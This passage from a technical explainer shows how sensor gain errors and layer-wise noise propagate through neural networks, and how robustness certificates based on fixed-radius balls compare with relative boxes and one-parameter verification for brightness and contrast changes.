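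These row sums also determine the effect of a common gain. If every ε_i equals ε, the output changes by εJx, which is ε(f(x) − c). This formula is exact for a ReLU network as long as no unit switches on or off. In the table, the products in the fourth column add up to 0.5, so the remaining 0.2 of the lead comes from the biases.

### Condition numbers

Rounding numbers in a computer causes relative errors, so numerical analysts have long studied how such errors grow. Their standard measure is the condition number, the worst-case magnification of a small relative error. *Componentwise condition numbers of random sparse matrices* (2008) defines three kinds:

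- A normwise condition number measures the input and output errors by their overall lengths.
- A mixed condition number measures the input error in each component, relative to that component, and the output error by its overall size.
- A componentwise condition number measures both errors component by component.

In the last two definitions, a change to an input that is exactly zero counts as infinitely large, which matches the multiplicative model.

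*Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) expresses all three condition numbers in terms of the Jacobian J. The normwise number is ‖J‖‖x‖/‖f(x)‖. The mixed number is ‖|J||x|‖/‖f(x)‖, where |J| and |x| hold the absolute values of the entries of J and x, and the norm is the largest absolute entry. Its numerator multiplies each column of J by the corresponding input, adds up the absolute values in each row, and takes the largest sum, which gives the worst case when each input has its own gain error.

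For the lead in the table, the normwise condition number is about 73 and the mixed condition number is 3.5/0.7 = 5. To first order, the lead disappears when the relative input error reaches one divided by the condition number. That threshold is 1.4% of the length of the input in the normwise case and 20% of each reading in the mixed case. The 1.4% figure is misleading for gain faults because the corresponding perturbation raises the third reading from 0.1 to 0.23. This change is small compared with the first reading of 10, but it is a gain error of 134% in the third channel.

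Beerens and Higham tested whether condition numbers predict which images are easy to attack, using 1,000 correctly classified digits and a small network with one hidden layer. For attacks measured by overall length, the correlation between the normwise condition number and the perturbation needed to change the class was −0.52. For attacks that changed each pixel in proportion to its value, the mixed condition number gave correlations of only −0.33 and −0.34. They suggest that these correlations are weaker because the attacks need larger perturbations, for which the Jacobian is less accurate. Another likely reason is that their condition number divides by the largest score, while the decision depends on the largest score's lead over the second largest.

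The same analysis shows where relative errors grow or shrink inside a network. *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference* (2025) studies rounding errors and gives the condition number of a nonlinear function φ at v as |vφ′(v)/φ(v)|. For ReLU this is 1 at any positive input, so a relative error passes through unchanged. For tanh it is 0.03 at v = 3, where the curve is nearly flat, so a 10% error shrinks to about 0.3%.

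Relative errors can grow sharply when a layer subtracts similar numbers. If a unit computes x₁ − x₂ for readings of 10 and 9, the correct result is 1. Errors of −10% and +10% change the readings to 9 and 9.9 and the result to −0.9, which ReLU replaces with zero. If a common gain of 0.9 scales both readings instead, the result changes only to 0.9.

### Common gain in networks without biases

A common gain has a particularly simple effect on a ReLU network without biases. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, prove that such a network satisfies

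f(gx) = gf(x)

for every gain g above zero. The weights of the first layer turn gx into gWx. Multiplying by a positive number doesn't change any sign, so ReLU(gWx) = gReLU(Wx). The factor g then passes through each later layer in the same way. It also passes through skip connections, which add or join the outputs of different layers.

In a classifier, the gain multiplies every class score by g, so the highest score remains the highest. *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias* (Geng, Ye et al., 2022) shows that the predicted class also stays the same after softmax, the function that converts scores into probabilities. The probabilities do change. Scores of 2 and 1 give the higher-scoring class a probability of 73%, but a gain of 0.1 reduces the scores to 0.2 and 0.1 and the probability to 52%. A system that rejects uncertain predictions could therefore reject a dim input even though its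 predicted class is correct. In a network that estimates a quantity, however, a 10% gain error causes a 10% error in the estimate.

The result requires that no step between the sensor and the output adds a constant. Standardization breaks this condition unless the training mean is zero. Batch normalization has the same effect because it standardizes values inside the network with averages stored during training. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) treats these stored averages as implicit biases and reports that they are often much larger than the explicit ones. Deleting only the explicit biases may therefore leave most of the added constants in place.

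How an input error passes through also depends on the nonlinear function. GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, turns an input of 1 into 0.84 but an input of 0.1 into 0.054, rather than the 0.084 that proportional scaling would give.

Markou (2026), in *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser*, checked whether f(gx) = gf(x) for a gain g in a trained network that removes noise from images. The network has no biases and uses a form of batch normalization that divides by a stored spread but subtracts nothing. For gains between 0.25 and 8, the relative difference between f(gx) and gf(x) was below 0.0001, the level of rounding error. A single layer normalization, which rescales each input by its own spread, raised the difference to about 0.9.

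A layer that removes a common gain is harmful in a denoiser, whose output should be as bright as its input, but it can be useful in a classifier. If the first layer has no biases and layer normalization follows directly, the normalization removes a common gain almost completely, and biases in later layers do not restore its effect. This fails if a skip connection carries the unnormalized signal around the normalization.

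Mohan and colleagues removed biases to make denoisers work at levels of additive noise absent from training. They compared four network designs with and without biases. In one example, they trained both versions on noise with a standard deviation of up to 10, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, and tested them at 90. The version without biases removed the noise well, but the version with biases performed poorly. In networks with biases, the constant part of the output was small at the noise levels used in training but grew rapidly at higher levels.

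### Common gain in networks with biases

Most networks have biases, and a common gain changes the balance between these constants and the signal. Srinivas and Fleuret treat the biases as additional inputs. Multiplying the readings and all the biases by the same positive number then multiplies the output by that number. It follows that

f(gx; b) = gf(x; b/g).

Dimming the input to a tenth of its brightness therefore has the same effect on the decision as making every bias in every layer ten times larger. As g approaches zero, the scores approach those for an all-zero input, and the decision depends only on the biases. For a very bright input, the biases become negligible, and the decision approaches what it would be without them.

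A small network shows how dimming can reverse a decision. It has two readings, two hidden units and two classes:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂),

score A = h₁ and score B = h₂ + 3.

For readings of 10 and 1, the scores are 8 and 4, so the network selects A. The table shows the effect of multiplying both readings by the same gain.

| Gain g | Readings | Score A | Score B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
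| 2 | 20, 2 | 18 | 5 | A |
| 1 | 10, 1 | 8 | 4 | A |
| 0.6 | 6, 0.6 | 4 | 3.6 | A |
| 0.5 | 5, 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | B |
| 0.1 | 1, 0.1 | 0 | 3.1 | B |

At a gain of 0.5, the equivalent network takes the original readings and has doubled biases of −4 and 6. Its scores are 6 and 7, and multiplying them by 0.5 gives 3 and 3.5, as in the table. Without biases, the scores would be 10g and g, and A would win at every gain.

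As long as the first hidden unit is active, A's lead is 9g − 5. The 9 is the sum of the derivatives times the readings, and the −5 comes from the biases. The decision changes at g = 5/9, or about 0.56. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) shows that any ReLU network has this split between a signal part (here 9g) and a bias part (here −5), which stays constant until a unit switches. Dimming can reverse a decision when the bias part favors another class, and brightening can reverse one when the bias part favors the winner but the signal part opposes it.

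Some faulty sensors have gains below 0.56, according to the scale factors that Balaban and colleagues collected. Gain errors that differ between the two readings can reverse this decision at smaller sizes than a common gain error. Errors of −37% in the first reading and +37% in the second are enough, while a common gain has to fall by 44%. A positive offset shared by both readings does not change the lead, because it raises both scores equally.

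Geng and colleagues measured the effect of dimming on trained classifiers by multiplying test images by factors between 1 and 0.0001. They trained each network with and without biases. The table gives some accuracies in percent.

| Images and network | Without biases, every factor | With biases, factor 1 | Factor 0.25 | Factor 0.1 | Factor 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), dense | 88.3 | 88.1 | 87.1 | 79.5 | 42.8 |
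| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST), convolutional | 89.0 | 89.1 | 67.1 | 24.2 | 10.1 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100), ResNet18 | 67.3 | 67.6 | 19.9 | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| Photographs (ImageNet), ResNet50 | 73.8 | 75.4 | 66.7 | 47.3 | 3.4 |

Removing the biases lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on undimmed ImageNet photographs and by almost nothing on the other sets. At a dimming factor of 0.001, the ImageNet network with biases was right 0.1% of the time, the same as if it gave every image the same answer with 1,000 equally common classes. The formula predicts this constant answer when the input is close to zero.

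The constant accuracy without biases follows from the algebra, so it doesn't show how these networks would perform on photographs taken in the dark. Multiplying a stored image by 0.1 also shrinks its noise tenfold, but a real camera's read noise stays the same in dim light.

Geng and colleagues also trained the networks with biases on dimmed copies of the images. These networks performed about as well as the ones without biases at dimming factors from 0.25 to 0.01, but still did poorly at 0.001 and below. Training on rescaled inputs can therefore replace a change in the network's design when the changes in a common gain are moderate.

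## What happens when noise enters at every layer?

A sensor error enters a network once, at the input, but some networks also pick up new noise at every layer, so the disturbance accumulates with depth. This happens in analog hardware, which calculates with light, electric currents or radio waves instead of digital numbers. *Internal noise in hardware deep and recurrent neural networks helps with learning* (2025) describes an optical experiment that found both additive and multiplicative noise in single neurons. Engineers also add multiplicative noise on purpose through dropout, a training method that multiplies each neuron's output by a random factor, either zero or a constant above one that keeps the average the same.

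### How the variance grows

Pretorius, Van Biljon and colleagues (2018), in *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks*, calculated how additive and multiplicative noise accumulate across the layers of an untrained network. Their mean-field analysis follows the variance of the values in a very wide layer instead of each value separately. In the simplest case, the network has dense ReLU layers without biases. Its weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ_w²/n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. New noise enters just before each layer's weights.

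Let q be the variance of a layer's values before ReLU, which halves their mean square to q/2. Additive noise with mean zero increases this by μ₂, the noise's second moment, which is the mean of its square. Multiplicative noise is a random factor with mean one, and it multiplies the mean square by the factor's second moment μ₂. The next weights multiply the result by σ_w², so the variance q′ in the next layer is

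q′ = σ_w²(q/2 + μ₂) for additive noise, and

q′ = σ_w²μ₂q/2 for multiplicative noise.

He initialization sets σ_w² = 2, which keeps the variance constant when there is no noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, its second moment is 0.25² = 0.0625 in the additive case and 1 + 0.25² = 1.0625 in the multiplicative case. Additive noise adds 0.125 to the variance at each layer, or 6.25 over 50 layers. Multiplicative noise multiplies the variance by 1.0625 at each layer, or by about 21 over 50 layers.

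| Initial variance | After 50 layers, additive noise | After 50 layers, multiplicative noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.35 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 7.25 | 20.7 |
| 10 | 16.25 | 207 |

Additive noise harms weak signals most. The strongest signal in the table starts with 100 times the variance of the weakest but ends with only 2.6 times as much. Multiplicative noise keeps this ratio at 100, although it makes all the variances grow exponentially.

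### Balancing multiplicative noise

Smaller initial weights can cancel the growth from multiplicative noise. The variance stays constant if σ_w²μ₂/2 = 1, so Pretorius and colleagues recommend

σ_w² = 2/μ₂.

Pretorius and colleagues call this a critical initialization because the signal grows with any larger weight variance and fades with any smaller one. For noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, the balanced value is 1.88 instead of 2. If dropout keeps each neuron with probability p, the second moment of the noise is 1/p and the balanced value is 2p. At p = 0.5 this equals 1, the value used in the older Xavier initialization. The researchers suggest this match may help explain why engineers had early success with 50% dropout.

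The balance matters most in very deep networks. With He initialization and p = 0.6, the variance grows by a factor of 1.67 per layer, so a variance that starts at 1 exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number after about 174 layers. Pretorius and colleagues trained 200-layer networks with this amount of dropout to reconstruct images. The networks with He initialization overflowed during the first pass and did not learn. With the balanced setting, the variance stayed roughly constant and the training error began to fall.

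At moderate depth, balancing makes little difference. Pretorius, Eloff and colleagues (2019), in *If dropout limits trainable depth, does critical initialisation still matter?*, trained more than 12,000 networks with 2 to 20 layers on four image datasets. Training speed and accuracy did not differ significantly across a wide range of initial weight variances, and only extreme values did worse than the balanced one. The recursion suggests that this is because the variance grows slowly. With multiplicative noise of standard deviation 0.25, He initialization makes the weights only 3% larger than the balanced setting does, and the variance rises by a factor of 1.8 over ten layers.

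The balanced setting also keeps the variance of gradients, the derivatives that training sends backward through the network, constant across layers of equal width. With dropout, the weights multiply this variance by 2p, ReLU by 1/2, and the noise by 1/p, so the product is 2p × 1/2 × 1/p = 1. *Dropout Universality* (Fernandez Sarmiento, 2026) includes the noise factor. The 2018 paper omits it from its equation and concludes that gradients shrink at this setting unless each layer is wider than the one before.

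### Why additive noise has no balanced setting

With additive noise, each layer multiplies the existing variance by σ_w²/2 and then adds σ_w²μ₂. Preserving the input's contribution requires σ_w² = 2, but the noise then adds 2μ₂ to the variance at every layer. Pretorius and colleagues conclude that no critical initialization exists for any amount of additive noise.

Their abstract goes further and describes the signal as exploding regardless of the noise distribution, which is true only if σ_w² is at least 2. Below 2, the variance settles at

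q* = σ_w²μ₂/(1 − σ_w²/2).

This steady variance comes entirely from the noise, because the input's contribution shrinks by a factor of σ_w²/2 at each layer. Pretorius, Kamper and Kroon (2019) include this case in *On the expected behaviour of noise regularised deep neural networks* and note that the limit does not depend on the input. Their formula omits the factor σ_w² in front of μ₂, which changes the size of the limit but not this conclusion.

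The next table splits the variance after 50 layers into its two sources, for an initial variance of 1 and the same additive noise as before.

| σ_w² | From the input | From the noise | Input's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.005 | 1.12 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 6.25 | 14% |
| 2.2 | 117 | 160 | 42% |

Stable variance is therefore a poor indicator of how much of the input survives. The network in the table with the most stable variance has lost almost all of its input. The network with exploding values has kept the most, because its weights amplify the signal early and noise that enters later is small by comparison.

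Weights with a gain above one amplify the signal as well as the noise from early layers. In the table, the input's share with σ_w² = 2.2 levels off at about 42% however many layers follow. This qualifies a claim in *Wireless Physical Neural Networks (WPNNs)* (2026), which considers networks where radio transmission performs part of the calculation and every layer adds noise. The paper argues that such weights limit the useful depth because they amplify early noise exponentially. A physical network would instead reach a limit because its amplifiers saturate.

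With a bounded activation function such as tanh, the variance can't explode. Pretorius and colleagues found that additive noise only moved a tanh network to a different steady variance. That variance may also contain little information about the input.

### How noise limits useful depth

A network has to do more than keep its values in a reasonable range, because different inputs must also remain distinguishable. Let c be the correlation between the values that two inputs produce in the same layer. A correlation of 1 means that the two patterns are identical except for their scale. If each input meets its own independent multiplicative noise, the correlation in the next layer is

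c′ = [√(1 − c²) + c(π/2 + arcsin c)]/(πμ₂).

The table shows how two pairs of signals change under this formula, with and without noise of standard deviation 0.25. One pair starts out unrelated, and the other is the same signal sent through the network twice.

| Layers passed | Unrelated, no noise | Same signal, no noise | Unrelated, with noise | Same signal, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
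| 1 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

After ten noisy layers, two unrelated inputs look almost as similar as two copies of the same input. Both pairs approach a correlation of 0.72, and the remaining difference shrinks by about 29% per layer. Without noise, the correlation between unrelated inputs rises faster, but two copies of the same input stay identical, so the gap between the two correlations closes more slowly. After ten layers the gap is 0.13 without noise and 0.02 with it.

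The formula contains μ₂ but not the weight variance σ_w², because changing σ_w² scales both signals equally and leaves their correlation unchanged. Balancing the weights therefore prevents overflow but can't extend the depth to which inputs remain distinguishable.

Pretorius and colleagues measure this limit with a depth scale, the number of layers over which the difference from the final correlation falls to 37% of its value. In experiments with 100 combinations of dropout and depth, networks deeper than roughly six depth scales had high error on new images. The table applies this rule to three noise levels.

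| Multiplicative noise | Final correlation | Depth scale in layers | Six depth scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.25 | 0.72 | 2.9 | 18 |
| Dropout of 10% | 0.63 | 2.3 | 14 |
| Dropout of 50% | 0.22 | 0.8 | 5 |

The factor of six fits the data, but no theory explains it. The rule also conflicts with the training runs. At p = 0.6 it allows only about six layers, yet the training error of the 200-layer networks fell. Pretorius and colleagues acknowledge the contradiction but do not resolve it. The error may have fallen because a network can reduce its reconstruction error by producing an average image, even if no information about the particular input reaches the output.

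Fernandez Sarmiento extended the analysis to weak dropout and other activation functions. For ReLU, the depth scale varies as the dropout rate to the power −1/3, so doubling the depth scale requires an eightfold reduction in dropout. For smooth functions such as tanh, the power is −1/2, so a fourfold reduction is enough. The difference comes from ReLU's kink at zero, where two nearly equal signals can fall on opposite sides and only the positive one passes through.

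### Trained networks

These formulas describe networks with random weights, and training can change the result considerably. Fernandez Sarmiento measured correlations between different photographs in a 12-layer ReLU network with 0.1% dropout. Before training, the mean correlation in the last layer was 0.90, and the predicted limit at infinite depth was 0.98. After 35 passes through the training data, the mean correlation in the last layer was 0.76, so training made the photographs easier to tell apart.

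Accuracy also depends on which layers receive the noise. In another experiment, Fernandez Sarmiento applied 20% dropout to three consecutive layers of a six-layer network. Accuracy was 43.1% with dropout in the first three layers and 39.5% with dropout in the last three. The proposed reason is that an early disturbance reaches more layers and therefore prevents more overfitting. This advantage doesn't carry over to noisy hardware, because engineers switch dropout off after training, while hardware noise remains. *Internal noise in deep neural networks* found that permanent noise did more damage in earlier layers.

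That paper attributes the damage to the weights that follow the noise. In one of its trained networks, independent noise of variance v in the 20 neurons of the first hidden layer produces an average variance of 13.3v in the sums computed by the next layer. The network then applies a sigmoid, whose slope is never more than 1/4, so the variance falls by a factor of at least 16, to no more than 0.83v. Large weights alone therefore don't prove that the noise grows from layer to layer.

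### Residual networks

Noise can accumulate much more slowly in a residual network, where each layer adds a correction to a running signal instead of replacing it. If there are L layers and each correction has a size proportional to 1/L, the error in each correction might have a standard deviation of s/L. When these errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total error has a standard deviation of s/√L, which shrinks as the network gets deeper.

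Maass and Chizat (2026), in *Dropout and Random Gradient Masking Are Asymptotically Equivalent in Large ResNets*, prove a result of this kind that also covers training. They compare ordinary dropout with a method that applies the random masks only to the weight updates and keeps the forward pass noise-free. The difference between the two disappears as depth and width increase. The proof requires smooth layers, a fixed dropout rate and corrections that shrink in proportion to depth. It covers noise in the corrections but not in the running signal, which an analog device could also disturb.

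### Noise shared by a whole layer

The mean-field formulas also assume that each neuron's noise is independent. In hardware, a fluctuating power supply could instead give a whole layer the same gain. In a ReLU network without biases, a shared gain only rescales the later values as long as it stays positive, so it doesn't change the correlation between two inputs or the predicted class. The average variance still grows about 21-fold over 50 layers with He initialization and a gain standard deviation of 0.25. The extra loss of depth comes from differences between the neurons' gain errors, which can't be identified from the variance alone.

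Shared additive noise also behaves differently from independent noise. If every neuron in a layer has the same offset, each sum in the next layer changes by that offset times the sum of its weights, so positive and negative weights partly cancel. If the offsets are independent, the variance of the change depends on the sum of the squared weights, so nothing cancels. *Impact of internal noise on convolutional neural networks* (2025) relates shared additive noise to the mean of the next layer's weights and independent noise to the mean of their squares.

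*Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025) lists pooling, in which several neurons represent the same value, as an efficient way to suppress independent noise in optical networks. Averaging four neurons reduces the standard deviation of this noise from 0.25 to 0.125. With He initialization, the variance would then grow by a factor of 2.2 over 50 layers instead of 21. Averaging does not reduce noise that all four neurons share.

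## Why do guarantees with a fixed error radius fail?

Most robustness guarantees for neural networks cover a norm ball around the true input x. In *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022) note that researchers often model corrupted data as additive noise, and they define an adversarial example as an input within a small distance of x that changes the network's decision. Analysts usually choose one distance for all inputs, bright or dark. A fixed distance suits an additive error, but not a 10% gain error, which becomes ten times as large when the signal becomes ten times as strong.

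### How the standard bound grows with the signal

In a network with Lipschitz constant L, a multiplicative error δ = x ⊙ ε gives the bound

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖x ⊙ ε‖ ≤ L‖x‖ max|ε_i|,

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The second step replaces every relative error with the largest one, which loses nothing if all channels have errors of the same percentage.

With L = 2 and a 10% error in every channel, the readings (10, 1, 0.1) give a bound of 2.01. Readings ten times as large give 20.1. The bound grows in proportion to the readings, so it has no upper limit if they have none. When every channel has a relative error of size e, the measured input lies outside a ball of radius r around the true input as soon as the true input's length exceeds r/e.

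The true output change may stay small even when the bound grows. For example, tanh has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the bound for a 10% gain error at x = 10 is 1. The actual change is about 0.000000004 because the curve is almost flat at that point. For any positive input, a 10% gain error changes the output by no more than 0.043.

A classifier's margin can also grow with the signal. A margin of m certifies the prediction against errors shorter than m/(2L), or relative errors below m/(2L‖x‖). In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by ten multiplies both m and ‖x‖ by ten, so the certified relative error stays the same. An analyst who uses one radius for every input does not account for this growth in the margin.

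### A gain error in a small image

A color image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If their root-mean-square level is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, its length is 0.5 × √3072, or 27.7. A common gain error of 10% therefore has a length of 2.8, which is outside a certified radius of 1.5. The table shows how the same radius applies to darker images.

| Root-mean-square level | Length of image | Length of a 10% gain error | Largest gain error within radius 1.5 |
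|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27.7 | 2.77 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 | 11.1 | 1.11 | 13.5% |
| 0.05 | 2.77 | 0.28 | 54% |

The radius is too small for the brightest image and more than five times too large for the darkest one. Increasing it to 2.8 would cover the brightest image, but the ball would also include every other error up to that length. For example, seven of the 3,072 values could change from 0 to 1, which a 10% gain error cannot cause.

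A gain error common to all pixels moves the image along the line through the original image and the all-zero image, while the ball allows errors of the same length in any direction in the 3,072-dimensional space. Suppose the winning class's lead is a linear function that falls by L per unit of distance in its steepest direction. An error of length 2.77 in that direction lowers the lead by 2.77L. A gain error of the same length lowers it by only 0.14L if the cosine of the angle between the error and the steepest direction is 0.05.

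Much shorter errors can do serious damage if an attacker chooses their direction. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) reports an attack that lowered accuracy from 51.6% to 37.9% on a network that classifies images of this size into 100 classes. The attack could change each value by at most 1/255, so its error was no longer than 0.22. A 10% gain error in the bright image is about 13 times as long. Comparing the lengths of the two kinds of error is therefore a poor way to judge which is more dangerous.

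Some evidence suggests that networks tolerate gain errors better than unstructured noise, but this isn't a general rule. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) reports that the classifier was considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. In *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-based X-Ray Recognition* (2020), however, Tian, Guo and colleagues attacked X-ray classifiers with gain errors that vary smoothly across the image. In the dimming experiments of Geng and colleagues, a common gain alone caused large losses of accuracy. An engineer therefore has to check a particular network to know whether a gain error is harmless.

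### A bound for noisy inputs and its limits

Altinses and Schwung give two Lipschitz results. One of them, Theorem 3.6, bounds a network's Lipschitz constant by the product over all layers of the largest factor by which each layer's weights and activation function can lengthen a vector. The theorem holds for every pair of inputs, so it also covers multiplicative errors. Substituting δ = x ⊙ ε gives the bound above, which grows with the signal.

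Theorem 3.7 considers additive noise only. It states that

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖ + ½L_J‖δ‖²,

where L_J limits how fast the Jacobian changes from one input to another. If L is the Lipschitz constant for all inputs, the second term is unnecessary, because Theorem 3.6 already gives L‖δ‖. The formula adds information only if L is the size of the Jacobian at x, which is how Altinses and Schwung interpret it when they design their training method. The first term then estimates the effect from the slope at x, and the second allows for a change of slope on the way to x + δ.

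One can apply this local version to a multiplicative error if the network is smooth. If the readings double while the percentage errors stay the same, ‖δ‖ doubles and ‖δ‖² quadruples. The curvature correction therefore grows faster with the signal than the main term, so a bound that is tight for weak inputs can be useless for strong ones.

For a ReLU network, the constant L_J generally doesn't exist. The slope of a single ReLU unit is 0 at x = −0.01 and 1 at x = 0.01, a change of 1 over a distance of 0.02, so L_J would have to be at least 50. Between x = −0.001 and x = 0.001 it would have to be at least 500, and this lower bound grows without limit as the points approach zero. The correction block that Altinses and Schwung built uses ReLU, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Their training method measures the difference between the Jacobians at x and x + δ without dividing by the distance.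 That difference is finite for a ReLU network and can serve as a training penalty, but it doesn't provide the constant that the theorem needs.

A ReLU network has a simpler local guarantee, because the output change J diag(x)ε is exact until a unit switches on or off. A unit in the first layer that computes w·x + b can't switch while every relative error is smaller than

|w·x + b| / Σ|w_ix_i|.

The numerator is the unit's distance from zero, and the denominator is the change that errors of 100% could cause if they all pushed in the same direction.

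### Giving each input its own error limit

The simplest fix is to replace the ball with a set that depends on the input. If each relative error is at most e, channel i lies between x_i − e|x_i| and x_i + e|x_i|. For one known input, these limits are constants that form a box with a different width in each channel. Henriksen and Lomuscio (2023) point out in *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations* that common verification algorithms accept such boxes as readily as boxes with equal widths.

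Interval bound propagation, which needs the least computation of these algorithms, passes a lower and an upper limit through each layer. To find the upper limit of an output, it multiplies positive weights by the upper limits of their inputs and negative weights by the lower limits, then adds the bias. For the lower limit, it swaps the upper and lower input limits. ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so the algorithm can apply it directly to both limits.

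The small network that reversed its decision under dimming illustrates the method. Its scores are A = ReLU(x₁ − 2) and B = ReLU(x₂) + 3, which equal 8 and 4 when the readings are x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 1. If each reading can have a separate error of up to 30%, x₁ lies between 7 and 13 and x₂ between 0.7 and 1.3. Score A is then at least 5 and score B at most 4.3, so A wins for every combination of these errors. The same calculation shows that A wins for any error limit below 4/11, or about 36%.

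This network is small enough that we can compare the box with norm balls. The Lipschitz constant of its scores is 1, so the margin of 4 gives a certified radius of 2. The exact distance to the nearest input with a different decision is 2.83. A relative error of size e in both channels has a length of about 10.05e, so dividing each radius by 10.05 gives the corresponding relative error, which can be written as a percentage.

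| Certificate | Largest relative error that it covers |
|---|---|
| Norm ball, radius from the Lipschitz constant | 20% |
| Norm ball, exact radius | 28% |
| Box for separate gain errors | 36% |
| Range for a common gain error | 44% |

Even the largest possible ball misses errors that the box covers, because its radius is limited by the closest input with a different decision. That input is (8, 3), and reaching it would take an impossible gain error of 200% in the weaker channel.

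A relative box has zero width where the reading is zero, so it excludes offsets and read noise there. An engineer can include them by adding a constant a to each limit, making it a + e|x_i|. For the readings (10, 1, 0.1), with a = 0.05 and e = 10%, the limits are 1.05, 0.15 and 0.06. The same verifier works for this mixed model without changes.

Standardization requires more care because the analyst must calculate the error limits from the raw readings. For the thermometer with a 1% gain error at 310 K, applying the 1% to the standardized reading would give about a thirtieth of the correct limit.

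A benchmark in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* applies local verification to sensor data from aircraft. Collins Aerospace supplied three networks that estimate the remaining life of a mechanical component from a time series of measurements. The robustness tests change 2 to 16 inputs by 5% to 40%. The description doesn't specify whether these are percentages of the reading, which would represent a gain error, or of the sensor's range, which would represent an offset.

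### A uniform bound for a limited sensor range

Real sensors have a maximum reading, which restores a bound that holds for every input. If each of n channels reads between 0 and M, the input's Euclidean norm is at most M√n, and a relative error of at most e changes the output of a network with Lipschitz constant L by at most LeM√n. For the image, M is 1 and n is 3,072, so a 10% gain error has a norm of at most about 5.5.

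This bound is valid but loose. It is twice the length of the gain error for the image with a root-mean-square level of 0.5, and 20 times the length for the image with a level of 0.05. A certificate based on this bound would require the network to have a margin above 11L on every image, including the dark ones.

The bound also depends on what M describes. If M is the limit of the sensor's output, true values may exceed it, and clipping can cause an error much larger than 10%. To bound that error, the analyst needs a limit on the physical quantity itself.

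### Verifying a common gain as one parameter

The box treats each channel as if it had its own gain, so it includes many combinations that a common gain can't produce. An exact description has only one unknown, the gain g. The analyst fixes the image x, treats g as the network's only input, and checks whether the decision stays the same for all g between 1 − e and 1 + e.

A verifier covers the whole interval of g, whereas testing many individual values could miss a change in the decision between two of them. For a fixed image x, multiplication by g is a linear layer that takes g as its only input and outputs one value per pixel. The analyst can place this layer in front of the original network and pass the combined network to an existing verifier.

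This step does not tighten the limits that interval propagation computes. Henriksen and Lomuscio prove this for a brightness change that adds the same unknown amount to every pixel. After the first layer, each pixel has its own upper and lower limit, and the algorithm no longer records that all pixels change by the same amount. The final limits are therefore the same as for independent errors of the same size. For a common gain, the same argument gives the limits of the relative box.

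Suppose the small network has a common gain g between 0.6 and 1.4. Interval propagation gives a lower bound of 4 for score A and an upper bound of 4.4 for score B, so it can't certify the decision. But these two values can't occur together, because A reaches 4 only when g is 0.6 and B reaches 4.4 only when g is 1.4.

Symbolic interval propagation avoids this problem by keeping each limit as a formula in g. Here, A = 10g − 2 and B = g + 3, so A's lead is 9g − 5, which is at least 0.4 over this range. Where a ReLU unit could be either on or off, the method replaces it with two straight lines, one above the true function and one below. These lines make the method approximate in larger networks, but it still keeps much of the connection between the pixels.

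If the approximation is too loose, the verifier can divide the range of g and check each part separately. Ten parts require only ten checks, but if each of 3,072 values had its own gain, dividing every range in half would produce 2³⁰⁷² combinations to check.

The runway study's method also reduces the number of calls to the verifier by nearly 60%, because it infers some results from earlier checks. For example, a network that keeps its decision for every contrast change up to 10% also does so for every change up to 5%.

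### Results for brightness and contrast

Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, describe a general tool of this kind called Semantify-NN. For brightness and contrast, its added layer calculates

(1 + ε_c)x + ε_b

and clips the result to between 0 and 1. Here ε_c is a common gain error and ε_b a common offset. Two ReLU functions can perform the clipping exactly, so the whole image change becomes part of the network.

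The researchers compared this method with boxes on 200 test images, each with a randomly chosen wrong class as the target. Their most detailed results for light levels concern lightness, a color property that runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. The table gives the average change each method could certify. The last column gives the average smallest change at which a grid search found a wrong decision.

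| Network | Equal box | Weighted box | One parameter | One parameter, range divided | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, dense | 0.00043 | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, convolutional | 0.00096 | 0.002 | 0.080 | 0.273 | 0.303 |
| Traffic signs, dense | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |

Giving each pixel its own width only about doubled the certified change. Treating the change as one parameter multiplied the certified value by another 27 to 47, and dividing the range brought it to at least 90% of the value from the grid search. Therefore, for changes that affect the whole image together, most of the looseness came from treating the pixels as independent.

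These figures don't measure a pure gain error, because a change in lightness adds the same amount to every gray pixel, while it scales the three color values of a dark colored pixel by a common factor. Mohapatra and colleagues also certified brightness changes combined with contrast changes of up to 1%, 3% and 5%, and presented those results in a graph.

### Gain that varies smoothly across an image

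Uneven lighting or an imperfect scanner can give each part of an image a slightly different gain. A bias field describes this pattern with a polynomial in the pixel's position. If u and v are the horizontal and vertical positions on a scale from 0 to 1, a third-order field multiplies each pixel by

Σ a_tk u^t v^k, with t and k from 0 to 3.

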